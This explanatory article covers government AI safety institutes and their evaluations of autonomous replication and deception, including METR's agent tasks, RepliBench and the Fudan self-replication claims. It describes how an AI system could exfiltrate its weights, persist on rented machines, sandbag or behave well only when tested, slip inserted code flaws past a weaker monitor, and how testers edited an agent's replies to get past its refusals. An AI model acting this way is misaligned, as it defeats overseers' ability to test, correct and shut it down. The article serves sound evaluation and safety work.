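# Government AI safety institutes and their tests for autonomous replication and deception

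## What a government AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, the European Union, Canada, South Korea, India, France and Australia followed. The institutes work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, which in the autumn of 2026 included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Much of their testing examines what a person could do with such a model, such as whether it would help a criminal break into a bank's network. They also test for things a model might do without anyone wanting it to, especially autonomous replication and deception. Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. Deception means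 that an AI system causes people to hold false beliefs about what it has done, can do or will do, in a way that serves its goal.

Developers also test their own models, and their safety teams have more access than any outsider to earlier versions of the model, its training records and the engineers who built it. But these teams work for the company that wants to sell the model, and that company decides what to tell the public about their results. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute, argued in 2023 that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". An institute's staff answer to a government instead. They still need the developer's goodwill, because in both Britain and the United States access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements.

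Most government AI safety institutes test models and publish some of the results, but unlike regulators, they do not prescribe standards. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026), drew a comparison with car safety, where the American regulator crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that the British institute "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's. The committee listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the British arrangements. An institute that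 finds a serious fault can therefore only tell the developer and ministers, who then decide what to do.

A standards body, such as the American agency NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), writes specifications and measurement methods for a whole industry. The distinction between a standards body and a safety institute is less clear in the United States, which houses its institute inside NIST. According to the institute's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it helps to develop guidelines and voluntary standards. It also leads evaluations of American and foreign models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

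### From a taskforce to an international network

The British government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial budget of £100 million and led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. On 26 October Sunak announced that Britain would establish an AI safety institute. On 2 November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, still under Hogarth. The UK government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described it as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest, with a mission to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The American government announced its own institute the same week.

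Japan opened an institute in February 2024. In April Britain and the United States agreed to carry out at least one joint safety test, and in May, at the AI Seoul Summit, governments agreed to link their institutes in an international network, though some of the institutes did not yet exist. Kenya, the network's only African member, had not announced any details of the body that would represent it when it agreed to join. The network later ran joint tests, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator.

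The two oldest institutes have both dropped "Safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present, longer name in October 2026, after a presidential order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, the order defines the new term as the same technologies that the law already calls AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The American institute's page still lists earlier work, such as an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, under the name CAISI.

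| Country | Present name | Founded | Parent body | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | Cabinet Office | None; voluntary agreements |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | None; voluntary agreements |
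| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None reported |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024, from a research centre of 2022 | Nanyang Technological University | None reported |
| European Union | AI Office | May 2024 | European Commission | Can request information, evaluate models, request measures and impose fines |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None reported |
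| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | None reported |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | None reported; focus on standards and identifying risks |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 | French government | None reported |
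| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None reported |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) moved to the Cabinet Office when the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet on the reorganisation. The institute's entry on the central government website, in a copy of November 2026, also describes it as part of the Cabinet Office. However, the institute's own website still places it in the former department. Some accounts place it in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which was created in the same reorganisation and houses Downing Street and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve it, but the fact sheet assigns that office a new AI Taskforce, not the institute.

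The EU AI Office is the exception in the last column because it is a regulator as well as a member of the international network. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, it can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Resources vary just as widely. Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. Its American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about an eighth as much according to the Associated Press. Canada has committed C$50 million over five years and Australia A$29.9 million over four, while Japan's institute employs about 23 people. Membership of the network is therefore a poor guide to how much testing a country can do itself. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, of 1 December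 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening the British institute's expertise to other countries.

### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, AISI tested successive models on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks. The models' success rate rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Such a result applies only to the tasks and model versions tested. It does not certify that a model is safe, and it goes out of date quickly when models improve at this rate.

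Many tests, including those for replication, examine agents. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. For example, an agent asked to repair a faulty program can read the code, change it, run it and try again until the fault is gone.

Evaluators distinguish capability, what a model can do when it tries, from propensity, what it does without being asked. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but never write one unless a user requests it. Testers measure capability by telling the model to attempt the dangerous task and helping it do its best. They measure propensity by giving it an ordinary task that leaves an opportunity to misbehave and watching whether it does.

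Tests of what models can do do not settle what they will do spontaneously, or vice versa. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported AISI's December 2025 findings on autonomy. The institute had seen early signs of the relevant capabilities under tightly controlled conditions, but no spontaneous harmful behaviour. The second finding applied to 2025 models in the settings AISI had tried. By November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee could point to incidents in which agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

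Safeguards are protections meant to keep a model behaving as intended, such as training it to refuse requests for a nerve-agent recipe. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to defeat those protections, as an attacker would. AISI's red-teamers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The department also says that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, so the increase shows only that attacks take more effort.

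Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it, while the developer can still fix it. In one such test, AISI reported several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. The American institute has agreements for pre-deployment testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as CDO Magazine reported in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreements also cover assessments after release, which matter because developers keep changing their products and users keep finding new uses for them.

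### Why replication and deception count as loss-of-control risks

The AI Security Institute uses the research heading "Autonomy" for an AI system's abilities to conduct AI research, copy itself, manipulate humans and otherwise evade attempts at control. These abilities all carry the danger of loss of control, in which human overseers can no longer effectively constrain an AI system. Unlike misuse, loss of control does not require a person with bad intentions, although a careless or malicious person could bring it about.

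Replication would make a system hard to switch off. Operators can ordinarily stop a system by shutting down the computers it runs on or closing the account used to pay for them, because they know where it is. If an agent had copied itself to machines elsewhere, which it had rented with its own money or broken into, shutting down the original would leave the copies running. The operators would have to find every copy, as network administrators do with a computer worm. How serious this would be depends on the surroundings as well as the model. The largest models need expensive, specialised hardware, whose owners may notice an intruder or an unpaid bill.

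Deception would make a system's other test results hard to trust. Testers use evaluations to predict how a model will behave in use, and the prediction fails if the model behaves differently during the test. A model might deliberately underperform to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also recognise that it is being tested, which they call evaluation awareness, and behave well only for the test. Both would undermine tests of dangerous abilities as well as tests of honesty, because a low score on a biology or hacking test is good evidence that the model lacks the ability only if the model was trying.

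Deception and replication also make each other more dangerous. A model that could copy itself but hid this ability would appear safe on the replication test, so its operators would have no reason to prepare for copies. A deceptive model that cannot leave its computers is less alarming, because people can still shut it down if they discover the deception in time.

Nobody knows how close present systems are to such a situation. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, an article in The Straits Times, quotes a November 2026 letter from AISI. The institute wrote that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. It stated more firmly that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable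 systems.

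## The British institute's founding remit and what became of it

The British government set out its new institute's purpose in CP 960, a command paper (a document that ministers formally present to Parliament) published when the institute opened in November 2023. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then the science and technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment" because humanity was surprised by rapid progress in its own invention. The institute's mission responds to that experience. It is to minimise surprise from advances in AI, which is narrower than preventing harm. The institute would fulfil this mission if it warned ministers about a dangerous ability a year before criminals could use it, even if ministers did not act.

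### Three functions and four priorities

The government gave the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies, universities and the public. Competition law and trade secrecy limit what AI companies can tell one another, and developers had no clear channel for telling the government about risks, so the government hoped the institute could act as a trusted intermediary. The government cited nuclear power, cybersecurity and food safety as fields with similar arrangements. Companies would take part voluntarily.

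Developers already tested their own models, but the government argued that the state should test them too because companies' tests followed no common standard and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require knowledge that governments guard closely. For example, a tester has to know a good deal about nerve agents to judge whether a model's advice on making one would work.

The first evaluations would probably cover four areas:

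- Dual-use capabilities, which are abilities with both beneficial and harmful uses. Testers would measure how far a system could help someone with cybercrime, biology or chemistry, persuasion, large-scale disinformation or acquiring weapons.
- Societal impacts, including psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy. Some of this work would have to wait until after release, when testers could draw on usage data and incident reports.
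- System safety and security, meaning how well a system's safeguards withstand a determined attacker. Testers would attack whole systems as well as individual safeguards.
- Loss of control, the area that brought deception and replication into the institute's remit.

Under loss of control, the government said evaluators would try to characterise AI systems' abilities to deceive human operators, replicate autonomously, and adapt to human attempts to intervene. A system that can adapt in this way might, for instance, find another route to its goal after an operator had blocked the first. The government said more tentatively that evaluations "may also aim" to track the use of AI systems to create more powerful ones, which could lead to rapid advances.

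Elsewhere in the paper, the government wrote of "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to loss of control, but its detailed list of priorities mentions only abilities. This left unclear how much effort the institute would put into measuring tendencies. Ministers also did not present loss of control as an imminent danger. The UK government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described humanity's complete loss of control over AI as the "most unlikely but extreme" of the risks.

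### Tests without a verdict

The government also stated explicitly that the institute would not be a regulator, designate any system as safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. Under the paper's definition, an evaluation is not a pass/fail test. The AI Safety Institute wrote in a post about its first year that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'".

Part of the reason is that the tests could not support a certificate of safety. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by watching the model use it, but showing that it lacks the ability is much harder, since a better prompt or better tools might bring it out later. The government acknowledged that evaluations might not reveal the full limits of a system's capabilities or assure anyone that its safeguards work. A certificate might also weaken developers' sense of responsibility, if they could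 point to official approval after something went wrong.

The institute's lack of regulatory power also has practical advantages. Researchers who neither approve nor ban products can report a preliminary finding without having to defend it as the basis of a legal decision. Companies also have less reason to keep a model from a body that cannot stop its release, and the institute needs their models to do its work. There is some support for this second advantage, as the AI Safety Institute reported after its first year that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with it on testing their most advanced models.

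However, the institute may have been refused a model even though it had given up any power over releases. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

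The reasons for not letting the institute decide whether a model is safe enough do not rule out giving that decision to another body. A separate regulator could demand changes or delay a release based on the institute's findings, while the institute remained a research organisation. Companies might then become more guarded with the institute, unless the law also required them to give it access. Britain has not tried this arrangement, so developers remain free to ignore what the institute tells them.

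### How the institute planned to test

On 9 February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) published its approach to evaluations, which describes four techniques. The simplest is the automated capability assessment, in which testers put a fixed set of questions to a model and score the answers. The institute had analysed how a set of models performed on 101 microbiology questions, and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Such question sets cover many topics but not in depth, and the institute used them to decide where its experts should look more closely.

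The experts then red-team the model, which in the institute's plan also included exploring what it could do. In work with a partner company before the Bletchley summit, users immediately got past a model's safeguards with basic prompting and obtained help with a dual-use task. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. In some cases the testers needed no special method because harmful requests did not trigger the safeguards.

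A human uplift evaluation measures how much a model helps a person with a harmful task, compared with existing tools such as internet search. Ideally, one group attempts the task with the model and a similar group attempts it without. The institute's early work did not meet this standard. In a study of whether models could help novices carry out cyberattacks, experts compared models' performance on separate stages of an attack with that of human specialists, but no group of novices tried the same tasks unaided. Its conclusion that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks therefore rested on expert judgement rather than measured uplift.

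The fourth technique is agent evaluation. In one demonstration for the summit, an outside partner instructed an agent to steal a volunteer student's login details, with no further guidance. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an email account or designing a fake university website. The institute concluded that agents of the time could carry out parts of such a plan but regularly got stuck. It also stressed that its summit demonstrations were illustrations for policymakers, not robust evaluation research.

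The February document already narrowed the command paper's priorities. Under misuse, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological capabilities and on cyberattacks. The document renamed loss of control "autonomous systems". Its list of abilities kept self-copying and deception, added persuasion, and dropped adapting to human intervention. It also included creating AI models more capable than themselves, which the command paper had treated as something evaluators might track.

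The institute did not have the capacity to test every model, so it chose models by estimating how likely each was to have harmful capabilities, using rough indicators such as the amount of computing power used in training. It also considered how accessible a model would be, since more people can misuse one that anybody can download. Testers can learn a model's training compute before running any tests, but it can mislead them, because a developer with more efficient methods might produce a dangerous model with relatively little compute. The institute described these indicators as a starting point and said it intended to develop better ones. It evaluated 16 models in its first year.

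The institute kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A developer who knew the questions in advance could train a model to refuse or fail those particular ones, which would improve its score without making it less dangerous. The institute also planned to publish only selected results, withholding proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. These are good reasons for secrecy, but it makes the institute's evaluations hard for outsiders to verify. The government had made much the same complaint about companies' evaluations in 2023. The institute has reduced the problem somewhat by releasing Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, so other researchers can at least examine and reuse the tools.

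### From "Safety" to "Security"

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Kyle had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, whether or not they were openly available.

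The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Bias, unlike freedom of speech, had been one of its evaluation priorities in 2023, and the institute had done original research on it. In one experiment, its researchers asked a model for career advice for an imaginary teenager interested in French and history. When the teenager had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figure fell to 13%, and the model usually recommended becoming a historian. Kyle wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, including one that supports the development of remedies for discrimination. He did not say who would take over testing frontier models for bias.

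In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". That was a fair description of its work on weapons, cyberattacks and safeguards, but the same press release ruled out work on bias.

Loss of control stayed in the remit after the institute was renamed, although someone reading only the press release might have thought otherwise. In his letter, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He added that the government did not yet know the full extent of these risks but could not ignore them.

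The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) shows how the institute applied the new emphasis to its research. It lists six areas of risk, and a separate programme studies safeguards. The table compares these with the earlier priorities.

| Command paper, November 2023 | Evaluation approach, February 2024 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Misuse, limited to chemical and biological capabilities and cyberattacks | Cyber Misuse; Dual-use Science; Criminal Misuse |
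| Societal impacts, including bias | Societal impacts, including bias | Societal Resilience; Human Influence; no work on bias |
| System safety and security | Safeguards | Safeguard Analysis |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Autonomous Systems |

The old heading of societal impacts changed most. Societal Resilience, a new activity for 2025, covers dangers that could arise as many people and businesses adopt AI, such as overreliance on it, unstable markets and threats to infrastructure. The Human Influence team studies how AI can persuade, manipulate or deceive people in general, mainly through laboratory experiments with volunteers. The Autonomous Systems team also deals with deception, but it studies whether a model could deceive the people responsible for overseeing it.

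The work on autonomous systems became much more detailed. To study how control might fail, the team borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, including fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The team then divides each dangerous ability into smaller ones and builds a test for each, often with imitation websites and networks. It has used this method for 50 tasks on autonomous replication.

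The team also planned to study sandbagging in three forms. A model might misbehave so rarely that a limited number of tests would miss it. It might behave well until it saw evidence that the date was later than any likely pre-release test. Or it might recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

The agenda also included research on propensity, whose place in the institute's work the command paper had left uncertain. The institute planned to investigate whether models tend to preserve themselves, subvert controls or try to cause catastrophic harm, and to develop ways of detecting rare behaviour. The chapter on autonomous systems does not list the ability to build more powerful AI among its planned tests, though it does propose studying whether models might sabotage safety research. Some of the institute's plans remain secret, and the agenda omits the details of its work on dual-use science.

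### More staff and money, but no new powers

The institute had two dozen researchers in February 2024 and, according to a Longterm Wiki summary of one of its progress reports, more than 30 by May, when it also announced plans for an office in San Francisco. It now has more than 100 technical staff. In the command paper, the government had promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The Budget of November 2026 added £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. 10 Downing Street did not say how much of this the institute would receive.

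The institute's legal position did not change in the same way. Labour had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In December 2025, LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* pointed out that the government had still not brought a bill to Parliament. The article proposed making the institute the regulator. ControlAI, which campaigns for restrictions on superintelligence, claims that ministers had already promised to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that more than 100 parliamentarians supported the group's call for binding rules. The department responded that existing rules covered AI and could keep pace with it.

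The proposal to make the institute the regulator would give its findings legal force, but it would end the separation between testing and deciding that the command paper established. Staff would have to defend their measurements against companies with a great deal to lose, while the science of evaluation is still unsettled. Giving regulatory power to another body would avoid this, but that body would need enough expertise to understand the institute's findings.

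The command paper named policymakers first among the groups the institute should exchange information with. On 7 September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a committee of MPs, wrote to Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, to complain that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### The letter of November 2026

In 2023 the government wrote that evaluations could act as an early warning system for the most concerning risks. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the prime minister such a warning in a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute published it the next day at Burnham's request.

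Much of the directors' warning concerned companies' increasing use of their current AI models to develop the next ones, a trend the directors wrote was accelerating. As a result, according to The Straits Times, they believed that the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". This trend led them to warn tentatively that AI could outpace human control.

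ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* connected the prime minister's warning with the institute's measurements of cyber skills. The institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. These figures are good evidence of rapid progress in cyber skills, but weaker evidence about self-improvement, which also requires skills such as choosing worthwhile experiments and recognising when a result is wrong. The directors' uncertainty therefore seems appropriate.

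They were firmer about current safety techniques, which they said had "significant limitations", although they did not predict that the techniques would fail with more capable systems. A demonstration from the 2023 summit illustrates one difficulty. A less capable model checked code written by a more capable one, and about half the time it failed to catch vulnerabilities that the stronger model had inserted on purpose. The experiment was simple and used older models, so it cannot show how well today's methods work, but people will face the same problem whenever they rely on a weaker system to supervise a stronger one.

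Burnham read the main conclusion, including the words "highly uncertain", to a committee of MPs on 30 November. He used stronger language himself, telling them that "we're at the tipping point" at which AI could become a technology that creates significant harm, though he added that it was not "all doom". Downing Street's announcement that day left out the directors' phrase about uncertainty and said that the world could be approaching a moment when AI development involved little or no human input.

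Prime Minister Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He wanted the agreement to ensure that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report risks and incidents, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that the public can be confident AI is a force for good. The institute would publish proposed standards for discussion. Burnham also asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but announced no legal duty to accept it.

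It is hard to tell how much of this response was due to the letter. A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collected several commentators' reactions. The Financial Times noted that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. Tom Ough of UnHerd credited the attack and the letter together with changing the prime minister's mind, and thought it reflected poorly on him that this had taken so long. Andrew McDonald of Politico thought the government felt it needed to show it had the issue under control.

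Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasted Burnham's warning with the position of President Trump, who had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In Britain, Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, objected to the government's reliance on persuasion. He told ITPro that AI developers were unlikely to open their systems to inspection voluntarily, and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

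## RepliBench and the testing of autonomous replication

METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals, had already tried to measure autonomous replication when the British government put it on its new institute's list of tests in November 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes METR's tests of what it calls autonomous replication and adaptation. An AI system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, buy more computing power, install itself on new computers and improve itself there, and change its approach when a strategy fails. It does not have to be able to steal its own weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour, because METR wanted the definition to cover cases in which a person leaks or steals them.

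METR built four agents, three from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each of them 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a computer's files. One of the hardest was a phishing attack, in which a fraudulent email tricks someone into revealing login details. METR chose tasks easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent that failed most of them would very probably be unable to replicate.

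The agents succeeded in 9 of their 48 attempts. All four found the password, and the best also made a phone call through an online service, listed the BBC's most-read articles and looked up an election figure on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a usable Bitcoin wallet and installing an openly available language model on a rented server.

The AI Safety Institute also used the phishing task for its demonstration at the Bletchley summit, in which the agent researched its victim accurately but could not finish the attack. In a worse run described in METR's report, the agent made a plan and took more than 100 actions, but it researched a different person with the same name and tailored the email to that person. It then made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a website while trying to put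 the page online. The agent also refused to continue ten times. METR's staff overrode these refusals by editing its replies, because they wanted to measure its ability rather than its willingness.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate, but they did not extend this conclusion to the next generation of models. Better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and prompts it to plan, might have produced better agents from the same models, and so might further training. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI's extra training was meant to make it more helpful and harmless and was unrelated to replication.

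### How RepliBench divides replication into parts

The AI Security Institute took a more systematic approach with RepliBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) that it released in 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, the post that introduced the benchmark, the institute adapted fault tree analysis to work out what a model would need in order to replicate across the internet. It arrived at four abilities:

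- Obtaining resources. The agent needs money or computing power to run its copies. Tasks include opening an account with a cloud provider, which rents out computers over the internet, and passing the identity checks that financial companies carry out on new customers.
- Obtaining model weights. The agent has to copy the weights out of the place where the developer keeps them. The tasks use security measures of various strengths.
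- Replicating onto new computers. The agent has to install a working copy of itself on another machine. One group of tasks also tests whether the copy can do the same.
- Persistence. The agent has to keep its access to the new machines and avoid coming back under human control for a long time.

The institute divided the abilities further into 20 families of tasks, many with easier and harder variants. It has published different figures for the number of individual tasks. The post gives 65 in its text and 86 in a diagram caption, while the institute's research agenda of the same year mentions 50. The discrepancy makes little difference to the main results, which the institute reported by family.

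The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them from affecting anything outside it. Where possible, the institute replaced outside services such as cloud providers and payment companies with simulated ones, and the agents asked simulated people for money. This was safer than letting an agent try to replicate on the internet, and it spared real companies from dealing with fake customers. As a result, RepliBench measures how well models cope with the institute's imitations of these obstacles.

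### One attempt or ten

The institute tested seven frontier models and measured pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest variants counted. A model can score above 50% on this measure even if most of its attempts fail.

More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Evaluators can estimate it by running a task n times and counting the successes, c:

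pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that k randomly chosen runs all failed, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeded.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 runs out of 20. The formula gives a score of 1 − 18/20, or 10%, for one attempt and 1 − 43,758/184,756, or about 76%, for ten attempts. The same agent could therefore look weak or strong depending on which score the evaluator published. A pass@10 score of 50% is compatible with a very unreliable agent, because an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time has roughly an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

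The single-attempt figure matters more when one failure could expose the agent. An agent that tried to copy its weights out of a developer's guarded network might get only one chance, because a blocked transfer could alert the security team. Pass@10 matters more when failures do little harm to the agent's chances and nobody connects them, as when an agent applies to many cloud providers or asks many strangers for money. It is also more relevant to deliberate misuse, since a criminal who wanted an agent to spread could keep restarting it until it worked.

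The models' results varied greatly between the four abilities. They were good at using cloud providers' websites, renting machines of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but all failed the identity check. They also struggled to get past more realistic protections for model weights and to set up copies that would keep running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows a similar pattern in the institute's results for two of the models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did well at obtaining computing power but less consistently on the other abilities.

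The institute expected the identity check to become easier for models, because image generators had improved since it ran the tests. Relying on a particular obstacle is therefore risky, since progress in a field that has little to do with replication might help a model overcome it.

### From 5% to 60%

The AI Security Institute published a longer comparison in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The institute reported that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a selection of RepliBench tests, and that two frontier models had success rates above 60% by the summer of 2025.

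These figures cover 11 of the 20 task families. They are average success rates over ten runs of each task, so they measure how often a single attempt works. An average of 60% is a much stronger result than a pass@10 score of 60%, and neither figure can be compared directly with the scores the institute published earlier in 2025.

The selection included tasks from all four of RepliBench's areas, and the rise is too large to be explained by a few lucky runs. It also fits the results of the institute's other tests of autonomy. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. Replication requires many of the same skills, such as installing software, finding out why it doesn't work and trying something else.

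The average combines uneven results. In the third quarter of 2025, the top five models were still best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines they ran on. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so it leaves out the much stronger models of 2026.

### From the parts to the whole

RepliBench tests the components of replication separately. The institute concludes that a model that cannot do all of the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but it does not claim that a model that can do all of them could. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, published in November 2026, goes further and treats the combined success rate on sub-tasks as an effective estimate of a model's ability to replicate itself.

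Simple arithmetic shows why such an estimate can mislead. Suppose replication took four steps and an agent had a 60% chance of completing each, independently of the others. Its chance of completing all four in a row would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. But an agent that notices a failure can often try again, which changes the result considerably:

| Attempts allowed at each step | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all four |
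|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 13% |
| 2 | 84% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 77% |

Agents with the same component score could therefore nearly always fail or usually succeed. The number of attempts an agent gets depends as much on its surroundings as on its abilities, because failed attempts may attract attention or use up its money.

An average can also hide a step that the agent cannot do at all. If an agent had an 80% chance of completing each of three steps and no chance of completing the fourth, its average would be 60%, but it could not finish however often it tried. RepliBench's early results looked more like this case, because every model failed the identity check.

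An agent that always fails one step could still replicate if there were a way around that step. A human accomplice could pass the identity check for the agent, or the agent could break into other people's computers instead of renting them. The institute allowed for this by limiting its conclusion to "the model we are considering", meaning its own account of what replication requires. Failure on RepliBench is good evidence that an agent cannot replicate by the routes the institute thought of, but weaker evidence that it cannot do so by other routes.

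### Claims of end-to-end replication

Other researchers have asked agents to carry out the whole replication process. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested their models on separate sub-tasks in 2024 and early 2025, and reported that the models could do only a few of the important ones. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a December paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, claimed instead that existing systems could already copy themselves.

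The Fudan team extended the work the following March, testing 32 AI systems and reporting that 11 could replicate (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). They counted an attempt as successful if the system, without human help, started a separate copy with the same functions on another device. The system had to get access to the device, transfer its files, start the model and then start the software that let the model act as an agent. The researchers told it to replicate but not how.

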